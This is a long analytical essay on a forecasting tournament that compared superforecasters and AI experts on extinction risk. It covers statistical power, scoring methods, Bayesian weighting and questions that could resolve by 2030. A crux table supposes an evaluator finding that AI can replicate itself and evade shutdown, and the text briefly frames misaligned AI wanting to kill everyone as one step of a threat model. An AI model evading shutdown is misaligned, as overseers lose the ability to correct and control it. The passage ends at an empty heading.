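With 169 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.15, the test would miss it about half the time.

Luck makes the problem worse. A score on 38 questions is an imperfect measure of skill, and a person's estimate of extinction risk might be somewhat different if they gave it again a month later. Both kinds of noise shrink the correlation that researchers can measure:

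$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{accuracy}} \times R_{\text{risk}}}$$

Each $R$ is a reliability, the share of the variation that reflects lasting differences between people. FRI's summary gives no reliabilities, but 0.5 for accuracy and 0.8 for risk views are plausible. With those values, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.19, and a study of 169 people would have about a 70% chance of finding it statistically significant.

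By the same calculation, a measured correlation of exactly zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.24 to 0.24. If the measured correlation was 0.05, which most people would also call close to zero, the true correlation could be as high as 0.31.

A reliability of 0.5 may be too high. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger explains that participants had to answer only a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, though some answered all of them. If a score on 38 questions has a reliability of 0.5, a score on 15 has a reliability of about 0.28. There may also have been fewer than 169 people, since about 111 finished the tournament if the dropout rates one commenter gave are right.

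| People in the comparison | Smallest significant correlation | Equivalent true correlation (38 questions each) | Equivalent true correlation (15 questions each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 169 (everyone) | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 111 (those who finished) | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 30 (AI experts alone) | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Even the top row is consistent with differences large enough to matter. If one standard deviation in people's extinction estimates is a factor of ten, then with a true correlation of 0.24, the most skilled quarter of participants would typically give estimates about four times as high as the least skilled quarter. With a correlation of −0.24, their estimates would be about a quarter as high. The result is good evidence against a very strong link between skill and worry, but a moderate link in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

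People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so the correlations between accuracy and these estimates will tend to rise and fall together. Several correlations near zero are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one.

FRI's summary does not report the correlation between accuracy on the AI questions and estimates of AI risk. It describes a single short-run accuracy score per person, which could hide a real link between the two. Suppose that 7 of the 38 questions were about AI, that accuracy on them had a measured correlation of 0.3 with AI risk estimates, and that accuracy on the other 31 had none. If the questions are otherwise independent, the correlation for the whole set would be only about 0.13, which is not significant.

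There is also reason to expect the opposite correlation on the other questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which favoured people who habitually give low probabilities and who probably gave low estimates of extinction too. A correlation of only −0.14 on those 31 questions would be enough to cancel a correlation of 0.3 on the AI questions. The overall result doesn't show whether this happened, but FRI could check by scoring the AI questions separately.

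### People who were good at predicting other forecasters

In 2023, two years before these results, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced that the people best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. FRI calls this skill, which reciprocal scoring rewards, "intersubjective accuracy".

AI experts as a whole gave a median probability of 12% for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, but the fifth of them who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave 3%. That fifth may have been only about six people.

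It was reasonable to take this as some evidence for the lower numbers. Earlier research had suggested that people who are good at predicting other forecasters also tend to be good at predicting events. If the first group thinks extinction is unlikely, it seems the second group should too.

But correlations can't be combined like that. Suppose that skill at predicting other people has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy about events and −0.5 with estimates of extinction risk. If nothing else connects accuracy with those estimates, their correlation is the product of the two, −0.25. With correlations of 0.3 and −0.3 instead, the product is only −0.09, which a study of 169 people would fail to detect about four times in five. So the newer result is evidence against a strong version of the argument, but very little evidence against a weak one.

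The 2023 pattern may also have had little to do with skill at forecasting events. People often assume that others think as they do. In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Anyone who does this will get a poor reciprocal score, even if their own view of the risk turns out to be right.

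The scale of the answers may also have mattered. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.38%, so a guess of zero would have been off by 0.38 percentage points and a guess of 5% by 4.62. If FRI scored the guesses in percentage points, guessing too low could barely hurt a forecaster's score, which would favour people who thought everyone considered the risk tiny.

The superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than the experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whose views they may already have known. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Familiarity can't fully explain why better predictors gave lower estimates of risk, because the same pattern held within each group.

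Scoring forecasts against real events avoids these problems, because the price of hydrogen, for example, does not depend on what other forecasters think. Once FRI could do this, people with low estimates no longer appeared to have an advantage.

### The most and least worried thirds

Before it had scored any questions, FRI compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, looking for questions on which their median forecasts were far apart. In the short run, "you just don't really see much", Karger said in the interview, which Rodriguez and Harris published in September 2024. FRI's 2023 report, in a passage that a commenter quotes under FRI's announcement, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the two groups on 45 shorter-run indicators.

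This explains much of the later result. Two people who give the same forecast get the same score whatever happens, so if the worried and unworried forecasters mostly agreed about 2024, scoring their forecasts could not show which group was right. In the interview, Karger said he expected a "muddy picture" of whether the more accurate people were more concerned, and he called it "completely wishful thinking" to suppose that two years of answers would settle who was right. One reason he gave was that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start.

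Although the medians agreed, the result could have been different. For example, worried people could have scored worse if they had given much narrower ranges than everyone else.

The two camps probably agreed so much because each camp contained both experts and superforecasters, even though the experts were more worried than the superforecasters and more optimistic about AI benchmarks. Suppose experts made up two-thirds of the worried camp and one-third of the unworried camp. On the MATH benchmark, the experts gave 21.4% to the actual outcome and the superforecasters 9.3%. If worry made no difference within either group, the worried camp would average about 17% and the unworried camp about 13%, so the 12-point gap between the groups would shrink to about 4 points between the camps.

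This fits Karger's impression that experts who disagreed about the cost of the largest AI training run did not disagree much about risk. A person could be right that spending would rise quickly and still think that extinction was very unlikely.

### Why did the camps disagree only about the distant future?

The journal article reports much the same pattern among strong proponents of AI risk, who made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. Karger and colleagues suggest that people avoid wild forecasts about a year as close as 2024 because such forecasts would soon embarrass them. As that threat recedes with more distant dates, people feel freer to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. They think this would also help to explain why four months of argument changed so few minds, since people who weighed all the evidence impartially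 should have moved closer together.

The other possibility is that both camps expect much the same near future and disagree about what comes after it. Someone who expects AI to be very capable by 2050 and hard to control would forecast a high risk of extinction by 2100. Someone who expects the same capabilities but thinks governments and companies will keep AI under control would forecast a low risk. Both could make ordinary forecasts for 2024 without either being biased.

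Answers to the tournament's longer-range questions give this explanation some support. The experts' median year for an advanced AI system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, a modest difference compared with their eightfold disagreement on extinction. The experts expected an AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. They disagreed much more about AI's effects on the world. AI experts saw about a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters put it at 2% to 3%.

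A survey after the tournament tested the same idea more directly by asking people to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1% and the experts' was 6%. Without it, the same people's estimates for extinction from AI had been 0.225% and 2%. With the assumption, the experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so disagreement about when such AI will arrive explains only a small part of the gap.

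FRI then studied the dispute with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Yet both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, with the concerned group at 88% and the sceptics at 90%. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the questions, and Karger thinks the two groups largely understood each other's arguments by the end. FRI also asked how their views would change depending on the answers to particular questions due by 2030. Even the best of these questions was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that learning about progress in many AI capabilities would do little to change either group's view of the risk.

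In that study, the concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. They were closer on this question than on the period to 2100, which is evidence against the idea that people disagree mainly because nobody will check their answers. If that were so, they should disagree at least as much about the longer period. The comparison isn't exact, because the thousand-year question also covered disasters short of extinction, such as AI causing the population to fall by half or more along with a large drop in wellbeing. Still, the sceptics seem to have expected the danger to come later, rather than thinking there was none.

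Natural disasters are another difficult case for the authors' explanation. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, although nobody will check that forecast soon either. Karger suggests that historical data make this risk easier to estimate. That is compatible with the authors' view if lack of feedback matters mainly where the evidence is thin enough, as it is with AI, for people to find support for whatever they already think.

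Both explanations may be partly right. But even if forecasters are freer to look for evidence that supports their own view when nobody can check their forecasts, that doesn't show that the worried camp's estimates are too high. The sceptics' forecasts for 2100 are just as hard to check, so the sceptics are equally free to do this.

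## Does short-run accuracy tell us whose extinction estimates to trust?

The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, and they also put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times higher. Anyone who learns both facts will be tempted to take the higher estimate more seriously. That step depends on four premises:

1. The experts' forecasts about AI were more accurate.
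2. They were more accurate because the experts understood AI progress better.
3. The same understanding led the experts to their higher estimates of extinction.
4. It remains a good guide over several decades, and for an event that both groups think unlikely.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. Suppose someone accepts the claim about accuracy and gives each of the three later premises a 60% chance of being true if the ones before it are. They should then put the chance that the whole argument holds at about 22%.

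### Did the experts understand AI better?

The claim about accuracy is mostly sound. The main reservation is that largely the same advances led to all four AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlights.

It is harder to tell whether the experts were right for good reasons. They also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were wrong, so general optimism could explain both sets of forecasts. The best evidence that the experts had more than optimism comes from Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes. He found that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. One thought it was a big mystery how an AI could understand causality, until McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical work on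 cause and effect. These beliefs were specific to AI, and the next two years of progress counted against the suspicion of hype. If fewer of the experts shared that suspicion, their advantage came from more than optimism.

McCluskey's own case is a reason for caution, though. He was convinced in 2022 that people were underrating AI, but he had little evidence that he could put into words. Some of the experts may have been in the same position. A correct hunch about one burst of progress could come from understanding or luck, and four closely linked results aren't enough to tell which.

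### From test scores to extinction

The weakest premise is that the experts' understanding of AI progress explains their estimates of extinction. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, splits the danger into three steps: people build human-level AI by 2100, the AI is misaligned (it has goals its makers did not intend) and wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. Skill at forecasting MATH scores is relevant to judging the first step, but much less relevant to judging the other two.

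Most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100, with forecasts that Alexander puts at roughly 80%. If a superforecaster went from 80% to certainty and changed nothing else, an estimate of 0.38% would rise only to about 0.48%. The date also matters, because an earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research and more years in which something could go wrong. But even assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median was only 1%, compared with the experts' 3%.

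A bigger problem for the argument is that the superforecasters and experts gave nearly the same forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores in 2030, according to a passage from FRI's 2023 report that Alexander quotes. This may be partly because scores have a ceiling, so forecasts of fast and slow progress end up close together. Still, different expectations about benchmarks can't easily explain an eightfold disagreement about extinction if those expectations converge within eight years.

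In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger describes what the participants argued about. The more worried people expected fast progress to continue, had more doubts about aligning AI with human values, and thought people would keep using powerful systems. The less worried people expected progress to slow, were more hopeful about alignment, and thought regulation or collective action would keep risky systems out of use. The benchmark results have helped to settle only the disagreement about how fast AI would progress over two or three years.

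This is part of why Karger expected two years of results to settle so little. He notes that economists still disagree about how much the internet contributed to economic growth over the past 30 years, even though they have the data. Forecasting what AI will do over the next 30 years is harder.

Some experts may not have based their extinction estimates on knowledge of AI. Karger remembers arguments in which an expert cited Toby Ord's book as the basis for a forecast, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. If an expert took a figure from a book, that person's accuracy on the MATH question does not make the figure more credible.

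Defenders of the argument can reply that the superforecasters' real mistake may have been to misread what the test scores meant. Two people can expect the same scores while one sees them as narrow tricks and the other as signs of general intelligence. McCluskey guesses that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from disagreement about how powerful AI would become. The superforecasters may well have misread the scores, but higher scores on the same tests can't confirm that they did.

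### Very small probabilities

Even a good understanding of AI might not help anyone tell a 3% risk from a 0.38% one. Very little research exists on whether people forecast rare events accurately, because, as Karger notes, most such events never happen, which makes it hard to judge whose probability was better.

The problem is milder, but still serious, for probabilities as large as the two groups' estimates. If 20 independent events all have the same unknown probability and none of them happens, that favours 0.38% over 3% by a factor of only 1.7. It would take about 112 such events, none of which happened, to favour the lower figure by a factor of 20. The tournament had 38 answers, and many of those were about other things.

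FRI also found that estimates of small risks can be very unstable. It surveyed several hundred members of the public online, and their median estimate was 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then surveyed the same people again, this time showing them eight or ten unlikely events with their known probabilities. The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million, although FRI had told them nothing new about AI. The median for any cause fell to one in 15 million.

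Anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen, caused part of the fall. When FRI removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant only that the risk was as small as anything on the list. So one in 30 million isn't necessarily a better estimate than 2%, but the change makes it hard to take the 2% literally.

Reference probabilities can also improve a forecast. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was around one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure of about one in 50,000. FRI hopes to learn which ways of asking work best by checking answers like these against death records. It would then have to assume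 that the same methods work for extinction.

As of Karger's 2024 interview, FRI had not shown reference probabilities to superforecasters or experts. They would probably react less strongly than the public did. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes at about 0.004%, so they were willing to use very small numbers when they thought the evidence supported them. But even a modest effect would matter. If seeing a list of reference probabilities led both groups to divide their estimates by ten, the correction would be larger than the disagreement between them.

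### Forecasts over decades

There are few good records of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser looked for some in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, which has also funded FRI's work. He found that many old forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. But forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to show how hard the questions had been. Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of old long-range forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons. This doesn't show that long-range forecasting is impossible, but it does mean that neither side can appeal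 to a general record.

The nearest thing to a direct test comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasts were about things that change slowly: whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and whether borders would move. The groups were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 13 were experts on nuclear proliferation. Of the 34, 11 were experts on proliferation and nine on borders, though some people may have been counted in both expert groups. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

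| Subject | Experts' average Brier score | Non-experts' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The experts beat the well-educated non-experts on proliferation. Overall, they also beat a rule that always forecast the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. They had no advantage on borders. Errors grew with how far ahead the forecasts were on both subjects, about two and a half times as fast on borders.

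This is some reason to trust the AI experts over longer periods. Specialist knowledge can stay useful for 25 years, and accuracy lasted better on proliferation, where the specialists also had an edge at shorter range. The experts' advantage on AI in 2024 is therefore a mildly good sign for their forecasts of AI capabilities in the 2040s. But the causes of proliferation, such as weapons programmes and hostile neighbours, often last for decades, and it isn't clear that AI has anything as stable. Tetlock and colleagues also warn that they chose subjects that would give forecasters a fair chance, and that the forecasts covered a small part of history.

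The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. These are the average answers:

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one had used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the experts scored better over 10 and 25 years. But the two groups gave almost identical forecasts for 50 and 100 years, so knowing which group has been more accurate so far doesn't help anyone choose a forecast for 2097. FRI's tournament had the opposite problem, since its most and least worried participants mostly agreed about the near future and disagreed about 2100.

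The proliferation experts' good scores on nuclear war also depended on no such war breaking out. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the same forecasts as if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The experts' average Brier score would then have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues conclude more generally that a sudden catastrophe will ruin top forecasters' reputations whenever they had been more dismissive of it than other people. They therefore recommend log scores rather than Brier scores for catastrophic risks.

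### What is the superforecasters' record worth?

The case for trusting the superforecasters has a similar structure. They have a long record of accuracy, the record reflects a general skill at weighing evidence, and that skill applies to AI, distant dates and very small probabilities.

Superforecasters' track record is real, but it comes from short-range forecasts. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, where researchers first identified superforecasters, looked one to six months ahead, according to Open Philanthropy. When the tournament's forecasting closed, the end of 2024 was 26 months away, more than four times the upper end of that range, and 2100 was roughly 150 times as far away as the upper end.

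The tournament's results also give little support to the idea that superforecasters' skill is general enough to outweigh subject knowledge. They did about as well as the experts over all 38 questions, but worse on AI, where their skill should have shown up if it carried over fully to a fast-moving technical subject. A defender could answer that extinction from AI is only partly a technical question, because it also depends on wars, regulation and whether governments co-operate, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions of that kind. This reply is reasonable, and the results on AI benchmarks don't refute it.

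However, superforecasters' particular strengths are less useful here. Much of good short-range forecasting is finding how often something has happened before and adjusting from there. Astral Codex Ten points out that both groups made sensible and similar forecasts where there was clear past data, as with global warming and the number of international health emergencies. They disagreed about engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI, where nothing comparable had happened. For extinction from AI, people have to choose the comparison themselves, and their choice largely determines the answer.

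Karger thinks whose estimates to trust depends on how quickly the world is changing. In ordinary times, a record of accuracy on ordinary questions is a good reason to trust someone. When a technology is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it, it makes more sense to listen to them. AI since 2022 looks more like the second case. But the tournament's experts were not all at the frontier of AI research, so this argument supports asking different experts as much as it supports preferring the ones who took part.

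The superforecasters' case therefore fails to extend to 2100 for much the same reasons as the experts' case, and it is weaker on AI itself. But doubts about the superforecasters' forecasting are not evidence that the experts' 3% is right.

### Who took part, and who stayed away

The people in each group may not have been typical of it. Karger describes the experts as a convenience sample, meaning those who were available and willing. About 500 people applied, and the organisers chose from those prepared to spend four months on the project. The experts' links to effective altruism may have made them more worried than other specialists. The bias could also go the other way, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to take part. Karger is less concerned about that, since the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier surveys. This is only partly reassuring,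 because those surveys may have attracted the same sort of people.

The superforecasters were self-selected too. Three told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and that the questions would not be enjoyable. If many others felt the same, a complete set of superforecasters would have given a median below 0.38%. The true gap between experts and superforecasters could be wider or narrower than the gap in the tournament.

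Another complaint is about how seriously people engaged with each other. Karger followed the debates as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He doubts that the experts' higher dropout rate distorted the final medians much, because the people who stayed hardly changed their minds.

However, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% when they first answered in private to 3% at the end. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts may have heard good arguments or reacted to news about AI safety, or different people may have answered at the end. Anyone who wants to defer to the experts has to decide which of their answers to use, and their first answers were more accurate on training costs.

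### An update in numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much the AI results should shift someone who accepts the argument for the experts. The calculation treats the two groups' views as rival hypotheses:

$$\text{new odds on the experts} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{probability the experts gave to the results}}{\text{probability the superforecasters gave to them}}$$

The new odds give a weight $w$ for the experts, and the combined estimate is $w \times 3\% + (1-w) \times 0.38\%$. With equal weights, that is 1.7%.

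The ratios are 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Mathematical Olympiad. They multiply to about 65, which is the right factor only if the results were independent. If all four reflect one surprise, a typical ratio, such as their geometric mean of 2.8, is a better guide. A factor of 2.8 raises the experts' weight from 50% to 74% and the estimate to 2.3%, while a factor of 65 raises them to 98% and 3.0%.

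| Starting point | Before | Factor of 2.8 | Factor of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 80% weight on the superforecasters | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Equal weights, with a 22% chance that AI accuracy is relevant to extinction | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The last row uses the 22% chance, from the four premises, that accuracy on AI is relevant to extinction. With a chance that low, even overwhelming evidence that the experts were better at forecasting AI moves the estimate by just 0.3 percentage points. So the most important thing to decide is how relevant the AI results are, and we can't learn that from the results themselves.

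The likelihood ratios are also less certain than they look. FRI's percentages for the benchmarks are probably the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, but Bayes' rule requires the chance of the actual score. If the groups' forecasts followed bell curves of equal width, the ratios for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY would fall to about 1.8, 2.3 and 1.4. The product of all four ratios would then be 21 instead of 65, and their geometric mean would be 2.1. The combined estimate would change little, to 2.2% or 2.9%.

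Using only the four AI questions matters more. The disputed estimates are about AI, which is a good reason to do it, but FRI highlighted these four after the answers were known. Someone who used all 38 questions would find the groups about equally accurate and have almost no reason to move from 1.7%.

The calculation also assumes that one of the two groups is right, so its answer must lie between 0.38% and 3%. Karger rejects that assumption and thinks both groups' estimates might be too high or too low. Alexander's estimate is above that range. It was 33% before he saw the tournament's results, and he lowered it only to between 20% and 25%, partly because McCluskey's account of the arguments did not impress him.

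Allowing for such views changes the average a lot. If someone gives a 10% weight to a risk of 20% and splits the rest equally between the two groups, the combined estimate is 3.5% before any benchmark results come in. If that 10% weight goes to the public's estimate of one in 30 million instead, the combined estimate falls to 1.5%. A small chance that the risk is much higher than either group thinks moves the average more than all the evidence about who was better at forecasting AI.

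Finally, fast progress is evidence about AI as well as about the forecasters. Someone who still trusts the two groups equally could conclude that human-level AI will arrive sooner. The groups' median extinction estimates, assuming it arrives by 2070, are 1% and 6%, which average 3.5%. That is higher than any figure in the table, but the benchmark results are far from making arrival by 2070 certain.

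Forecasters drew different conclusions from the news. FRI went back to a few of the tournament's participants in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and most did not want to change their estimates. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Metaculus forecast for a catastrophe caused by AI rose from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and summer 2023.

### Should anyone use these estimates?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They think a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and that extinction from AI has neither. They think the estimates are guesses that look more exact than they are, and they would prefer policies that are worth having even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

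The public survey supports their complaint, since a list of unrelated dangers lowered the estimates by a factor of hundreds of thousands. But people who refuse to state a number are still guessing. Karger points out that people who argue about AI policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter, usually without saying how large. Published estimates at least let readers see where they disagree.

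Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses the tournament's estimates to ask whether faster scientific progress is good if it also brings engineered pandemics closer. He considers these forecasts the best available, and thinks critics need to explain why they shouldn't be the default. For ordinary deaths, he reaches the same conclusion with either group's forecasts, because even the experts' forecasts are too low for the risks to outweigh the benefits of science.

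Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the experts' figures, one version of his model counts against faster science if humanity's long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. The AI results don't help him much in choosing between the two groups, because his question is about biology and the biology experts were mostly different people from the AI experts.

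Karger advises working through a decision with each group's numbers. If the result is the same, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. If the results differ, decision-makers should be less confident in their choice. In practice this is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want, since both favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risks. The two approaches differ mainly on whether that range should come from forecasts.

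Some decisions depend less than one might expect on whether we trust the superforecasters or the experts. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, and count only the about 8 billion people alive today. If we use the experts' estimate of 3%, the policy would save 24 million lives on average. If we use the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would save about 3 million. Either would justify a very large expense. If we use the public's estimate of one in 30 million, the policy would save about 27 lives.

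## Which questions could tell us more by 2030?

The tournament's next large batch of answers is due in 2030. Most of its questions about disasters will do little to show whose forecasts to trust, because both groups expect no disasters by then. A few other questions could show much more, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run two further studies to look for better ones.

The most promising AI question with published forecasts from both groups is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent machines, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The table compares it with the two questions about AI disasters, using each group's forecasts. The last three columns apply to someone who starts out trusting the two groups equally.

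| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters | Experts | Weight on experts if yes | Weight on experts if no | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that general intelligence exists | 1% | 9% | 90% | 47.9% | 4 points |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.35% | 97.2% | 49.9% | 0.17 points |
| AI causes extinction | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0.01 points |

The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say yes, and the experts gave 9%. A "yes" would therefore favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only 0.99 to 0.91. It would take about 13 independent questions with these forecasts, all answered "no", to favour the superforecasters by 3 to 1. For AI catastrophe, the ratio after a "no" is 0.9999 to 0.9965, so it would take more than 300 such questions to reach 3 to 1.

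The average shift has a simple formula. If one group gives an event probability $p$ and the other gives it $q$, then someone who starts with equal weights can expect the answer to move those weights by

$$\text{average shift} = \frac{|p-q|}{2}$$

A question separates two groups well when their probabilities are many percentage points apart. The experts' forecast for AI extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but the difference is only 0.02 percentage points, so we will almost certainly learn nothing from the answer.

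About half of the time between the end of the tournament and the end of 2030 has now passed without an AI catastrophe, as both groups expected. The figures Hadshar gives imply that the superforecasters placed about 0.5% of this century's risk of AI catastrophe before 2030, and the experts about 3%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be consistent even with a high forecast of risk by 2100.

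The question about Bostrom was still open when FRI published its 2025 results. A "no" in 2030 might mean only that he had not commented, or that his standard was higher than most people's. A "yes" would partly repeat what we already know, since it would reflect a continuation of the fast progress that favoured the experts on the 2024 benchmarks.

### Climate, the economy and other risks

FRI lists several other questions for 2030, mostly without forecasts. The economic questions cover US spending on computer research and development, the share of people in rich countries who are in the labour force, and the share of US output from software and information services. The answers could show whether AI is changing the economy as well as scoring well on tests.

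The climate questions cover global temperature, the share of electricity from wind and solar power, the price of green hydrogen, and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air. Both groups were much too optimistic about the last two in their forecasts for 2024, but they could blame the short time that companies had to build plants. They won't have that excuse in 2030, so if their forecasts are again far too optimistic, they were probably wrong about the technologies themselves and not only about the timing.

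On pandemics, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. The outcome will show how well people forecast such emergencies, but because the groups agree, it can't show much about which group forecasts better.

The superforecasters gave a 0.5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030, 50 times their figure for AI and more than half of their 0.85% for a catastrophe of any kind. No such catastrophe had happened by October 2026. FRI will also track whether anyone uses a nuclear weapon in a way that causes significant casualties. That question is more likely to produce a surprise because it requires fewer deaths than a catastrophe, which would kill a tenth of humanity.

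### What would change the minds of the worried and the sceptical?

The tournament's organisers chose most of its questions without measuring how much the answers would affect anyone's view of extinction. In April and May 2023, FRI studied 22 people with opposing views on AI risk, starting from their disagreement and looking for questions that could change their views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, or by others in the effective altruism movement.

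The project's questions were about "existential catastrophe", which is slightly broader than extinction. It also includes a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and held moderated video calls in pairs. In each call, a sceptic and a worried participant had to summarise each other's view and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the risk by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public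 started paying to AI risk after GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

The participants narrowed their ideas down to 33 possible cruxes. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what the risk must be if it didn't. These are some of the medians:

| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried | Chance: sceptics | Worried group's risk, if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk, if yes / if no |
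|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government requires testing before AI models are released | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Evaluator finds AI can replicate and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
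| A solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people and don't always fit together exactly.

An answer in 2030 can show who forecasts well without being evidence about the risk itself, as in the first row. The two groups disagreed by 70 percentage points about whether the government would require testing, so the answer will be excellent evidence of which group forecasts AI policy better. By the formula above, it should shift the weights by 35 points on average. But the median participant in each group would not change their estimate of the risk in response.

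The question about progress in mathematics has a similar problem. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the worried group's figure. The worried group's median estimate of the risk would be 20% if this happened and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' median would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.1% if it didn't. AI has surprised forecasters most in mathematics since 2022, but these two groups were never arguing about mathematics.

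The alignment row shows how little the groups' concerns overlap. Solving alignment would almost remove the worried group's fears but leave the sceptics' estimate unchanged. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about AI swinging a democratic election. They would also become more worried after two AI disasters with large and growing death tolls, but they gave such disasters only about a 0.2% chance.

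The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters as a group would change their views on AI risk. This is strange, because the sceptics were mostly superforecasters themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably took a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new information, though social pressure might also play a part. The question doesn't help an outsider much, because it leaves open what that information would be.

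### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

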